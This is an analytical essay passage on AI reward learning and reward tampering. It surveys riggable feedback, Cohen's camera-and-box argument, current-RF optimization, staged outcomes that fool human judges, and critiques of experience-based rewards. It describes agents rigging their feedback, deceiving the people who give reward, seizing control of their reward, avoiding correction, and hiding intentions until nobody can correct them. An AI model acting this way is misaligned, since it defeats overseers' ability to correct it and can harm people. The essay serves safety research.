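Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the obvious objection themselves, that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava. If the new terrain in the table is worth 20, the robot gives up 24 by taking the detour. At the depot, suppose engineers repair the bridge so that it always holds, but the robot still considers every R from 0 to 5 possible. The worst case for crossing is 0, so the robot stays on the road and loses 3 per trip. In an ordinary house, where something is new almost every day, a robot like this might do very little.

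How little the robot does depends partly on the choice of baseline, which is needed to define a worst case because rewards are relative. If every candidate reward function gives staying put a value of 0, the robot will move only if it can find a route that all of them rate above 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines, and the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best. They suspect that this was because the new maps usually allowed a similar route, and they expect the right baseline to vary with the situation.

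Their main reply is that the robot should ask the designer. If it asks whether parcel B is worth at least two of parcel A and the designer says yes, the worst case for crossing rises to 2 and the robot leaves the road. The robot can use the same uncertainty that made it cautious to choose which question to ask. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead hands over to a mentor, who might do much better than the agent's own worst case.

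I find the first reply convincing for parcels, but it has a limit that more questions can't remove.

The robot can ask only about differences between reward functions it can represent. If it records terrain as a colour code, for example, probably no weighting of the colours matches what the designer wants, so each answer only helps it choose among wrong functions.

### Feedback that the agent can steer

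Asking also assumes that the answer doesn't depend on how the agent asks. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward while pursuing it. Such an agent can gain by learning a reward that is easy to satisfy.

They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability after a history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if

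P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where R now stands for a whole reward function and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment alone settles the reward, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in. A weaker condition, unriggable, requires only that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. If some policy changes that average, the process is riggable.

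In one example, a child has two possible actions, asking the mother or asking the father which career to pursue, and will accept that parent's answer. A banker's reward is easy to earn and yields 10, while a doctor's yields 1.

| What the child knows | Expected reward if it asks the mother | Expected reward if it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
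| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

In the first row, the child asks the mother and learns nothing, because it chose its career by choosing whom to ask. It would ask her even if she lived far away and the journey reduced its reward by 2, since asking her would still yield 8, against 1 for asking the father. Yet without the journey, a banker would get 10 instead of 8, and a doctor would get 1 instead of −1, so the journey is a waste by either standard. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable processes can lead to choices like this, which are certain to be worse under every reward the agent is considering.

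In the second row, no fact about the world decides the career if the parents disagree. Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why this is a problem. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing sides, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and throws the game.

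Their remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, such as asking the father. This counterfactual reward stays the same whatever the agent actually does, so any learning process becomes uninfluenceable. But the agent now has to predict an answer it may never hear, so an error in its world model can become an error in its reward. Being uninfluenceable also doesn't make the reward right, since a reward set by a coin flip the agent couldn't affect would be uninfluenceable too.

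### Two explanations of the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the problem remains even if the feedback is perfect. Two of them summarise the argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has seen:

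- The reward equals the number on the box.
- The reward equals the number the camera sees.

The agent cannot tell the two hypotheses apart by collecting more data of the same kind, because the number on the box and the number the camera sees have always matched. It can tell them apart by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will then receive a reward of 1, whatever the box displays. This refutes the first hypothesis, the one the designers wanted the agent to believe. Accurate data move the agent away from the intended reward here because the software receives whatever number the camera sees.

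The sheet of paper is harmless in itself. But if a person at a keyboard gives the reward, an equivalent experiment might be to deceive the person or take over the keyboard. The larger danger comes afterwards, when the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of its camera forever. The Conversation article points out that more energy would always help the agent guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it would compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

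In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the six premises of the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
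4. The experiment that separates the hypotheses is cheap.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, it is probably possible for the agent to gain lasting control of its reward.
6. The agent would beat people who tried to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Together, the second, third and fourth premises imply that an agent that plans far ahead will test even hypotheses it considers unlikely. Suppose the box is stuck at 0.6 and the experiment takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then earn 1 instead of 0.6 on every later step. With 100 steps in total, the experiment raises the agent's expected total reward if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 0.6 / (0.4 × 99), or about 1.5 per cent. With only five steps, the probability has to exceed 37.5 per cent.

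### Objections to the premises

Critics of the first premise deny that agents trained by reinforcement learning need to think about reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, which need not produce an agent that wants reward. Evolution is a common example, since it selected people for reproductive success but few people pursue that directly. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can learn only from real lives, while an algorithm can also train on imagined situations. He adds that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out during play what each game rewards. It could then try to control whatever observation it treats as evidence about its goal. This reply is stronger for agents that keep learning while in use than for a fixed policy on a narrow task.

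The second premise need not hold, and Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates it. An agent may also refuse an experiment because of what it already values. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AI, points out that many people avoid addictive drugs because they understand what the drugs would do to them. Similarly, an agent that has come to value a reward button being pressed might see no point in short-circuiting the wire behind it. One reader replied that this outcome is fragile, because a slightly more capable agent might care about the wire instead of the button.

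Cohen gives a case where the third premise fails. For a chess program, "winning is rewarded" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that scores the game. That difference in simplicity doesn't protect an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers. His interviewers suggested covering the camera now and then during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that "what the camera sees, unless the cancel button is down" would still fit the data. Adding this exception makes the unwanted hypothesis only a little more complex, though he would like researchers to find out whether such steps could add up.

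Designers can undermine the fourth premise by making an agent maximize only its next few rewards, as the five-step calculation shows. They can undermine the fifth by isolating the agent. In one of Cohen's proposals, the agent shares a sealed room with its operator, can only display text, and stops counting rewards before the door opens. It might still deceive the operator to earn reward, but it would gain nothing from plans that take effect after the operator leaves. The drawback is that the agent can only be useful through what the operator understands.

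One objection to the last premise is that other advanced agents could stop an agent from taking control of its reward. Cohen doubts this, because those agents would also want to control their own rewards and could accept an offer to join in. His answer assumes that the agents can trust such an offer and that their rewards are compatible.

The argument needs all six premises. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is about 53 per cent. The weaker claim that ordinary data can't distinguish the two hypotheses doesn't depend on the premises about power.

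### Judging plans by the present reward model

Designers can try to build in the refusal that Byrnes describes. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores it with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

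Suppose a robot can either make ten deliveries worth 1 each or rewrite its reward function to report 100 on each of the next ten steps. If it maximises the rewards it expects to receive, it will rewrite the function, because 1,000 is more than 10. If it instead judges both outcomes by its present reward function, it will make the deliveries, since rewriting the function would leave it with none. The second method requires a world model, because the robot has to judge an outcome before experiencing it.

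The principle can cause trouble while the reward is still uncertain. Suppose engineers have made the bridge completely safe, and the optimistic robot values parcel B at 0.56. If its owner corrects the value to 4, the robot will start crossing. At the current value, each crossing is worth 0.44 less than a trip by road, so the robot has a reason to avoid the correction. A designer can remove that reason by having the robot plan as if its reward function will never change, but then the robot can't prepare for the correction either.

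A robot can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself, for instance by covering a camera. Scoring the predicted state of the world instead of the predicted image addresses this if the world model represents that state and the reward model can read it. People's reward sketches protected the ReQueST agent from the movable blocks in a similar way, but the people sketching still judged only what appeared in a clip.

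### Outcomes that only look good

Paul Christiano's *An Unaligned Benchmark* (2018) describes a hypothetical, very powerful AI of this kind. The AI learns to predict what it will observe after any sequence of actions, learns from people how good those predicted observations are, and searches for the actions with the best score. Christiano uses it as a benchmark that a safe method should match in performance without sharing its faults, and he doesn't recommend building it.

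One fault of human feedback is that people judge what they can see. Suppose the search finds 10,000 plans that deliver a parcel, and people would rate the best of them 0.95 because the box is dented. It also finds ten plans that stage a perfect delivery for the camera, which people would rate 1. The search will choose a staged delivery, even though real ones are a thousand times more common.

This differs from model exploitation because every prediction may be correct, including the prediction that the camera would show a perfect delivery. A better world model therefore wouldn't solve the problem, and could make it worse by helping the search find more convincing fakes. Extra cameras, more time and AI assistants could help the judge, but only if the judge's ability to detect fakes keeps up with the planner's ability to find them.

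An agent may have a reason to steer feedback that can change its reward, but freezing the reward model leaves the original errors in place. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough.

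### Learning the reward from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose a reward that keeps changing. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's fitness. User feedback would adjust how the system combines these measurements.

In a critique published the same year, Byrnes interprets the feedback as setting the weights on perhaps 100 measurements. He argues that this doesn't help if a capable agent would do harm under every possible combination of weights. An agent that maximises fitness might force its user to exercise, and an agent that also needs the user's approval might force the user to give it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues face the same difficulty when the true reward is not among their candidate rewards.

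Byrnes also expects the usual way of fixing rewards to stop working. Today, developers notice bad behaviour, change the reward or the training environment, and train again. But an agent that plans well enough will treat this correction as another obstacle, and may hide its intentions until nobody can correct it. Limiting the agent to short-term goals could reduce the danger, but he thinks it would also give up the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive.

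Some readers were more hopeful. One suggested that developers may have to solve much of reward hacking before they can reach extreme capabilities, which would give them tools for alignment. Another expected patches to work in every case developers test and then fail in more extreme ones. A third argued that people care about the real world because of what evolution built into them, so designers should instil this concern directly or through imitation instead of relying on an agent's own rewards.

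Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward function and training environment probably exist, because some very capable and ambitious people have good values. But he says that nobody yet knows how to write such a function, and that researchers don't understand the part of the human brain that does the equivalent job.
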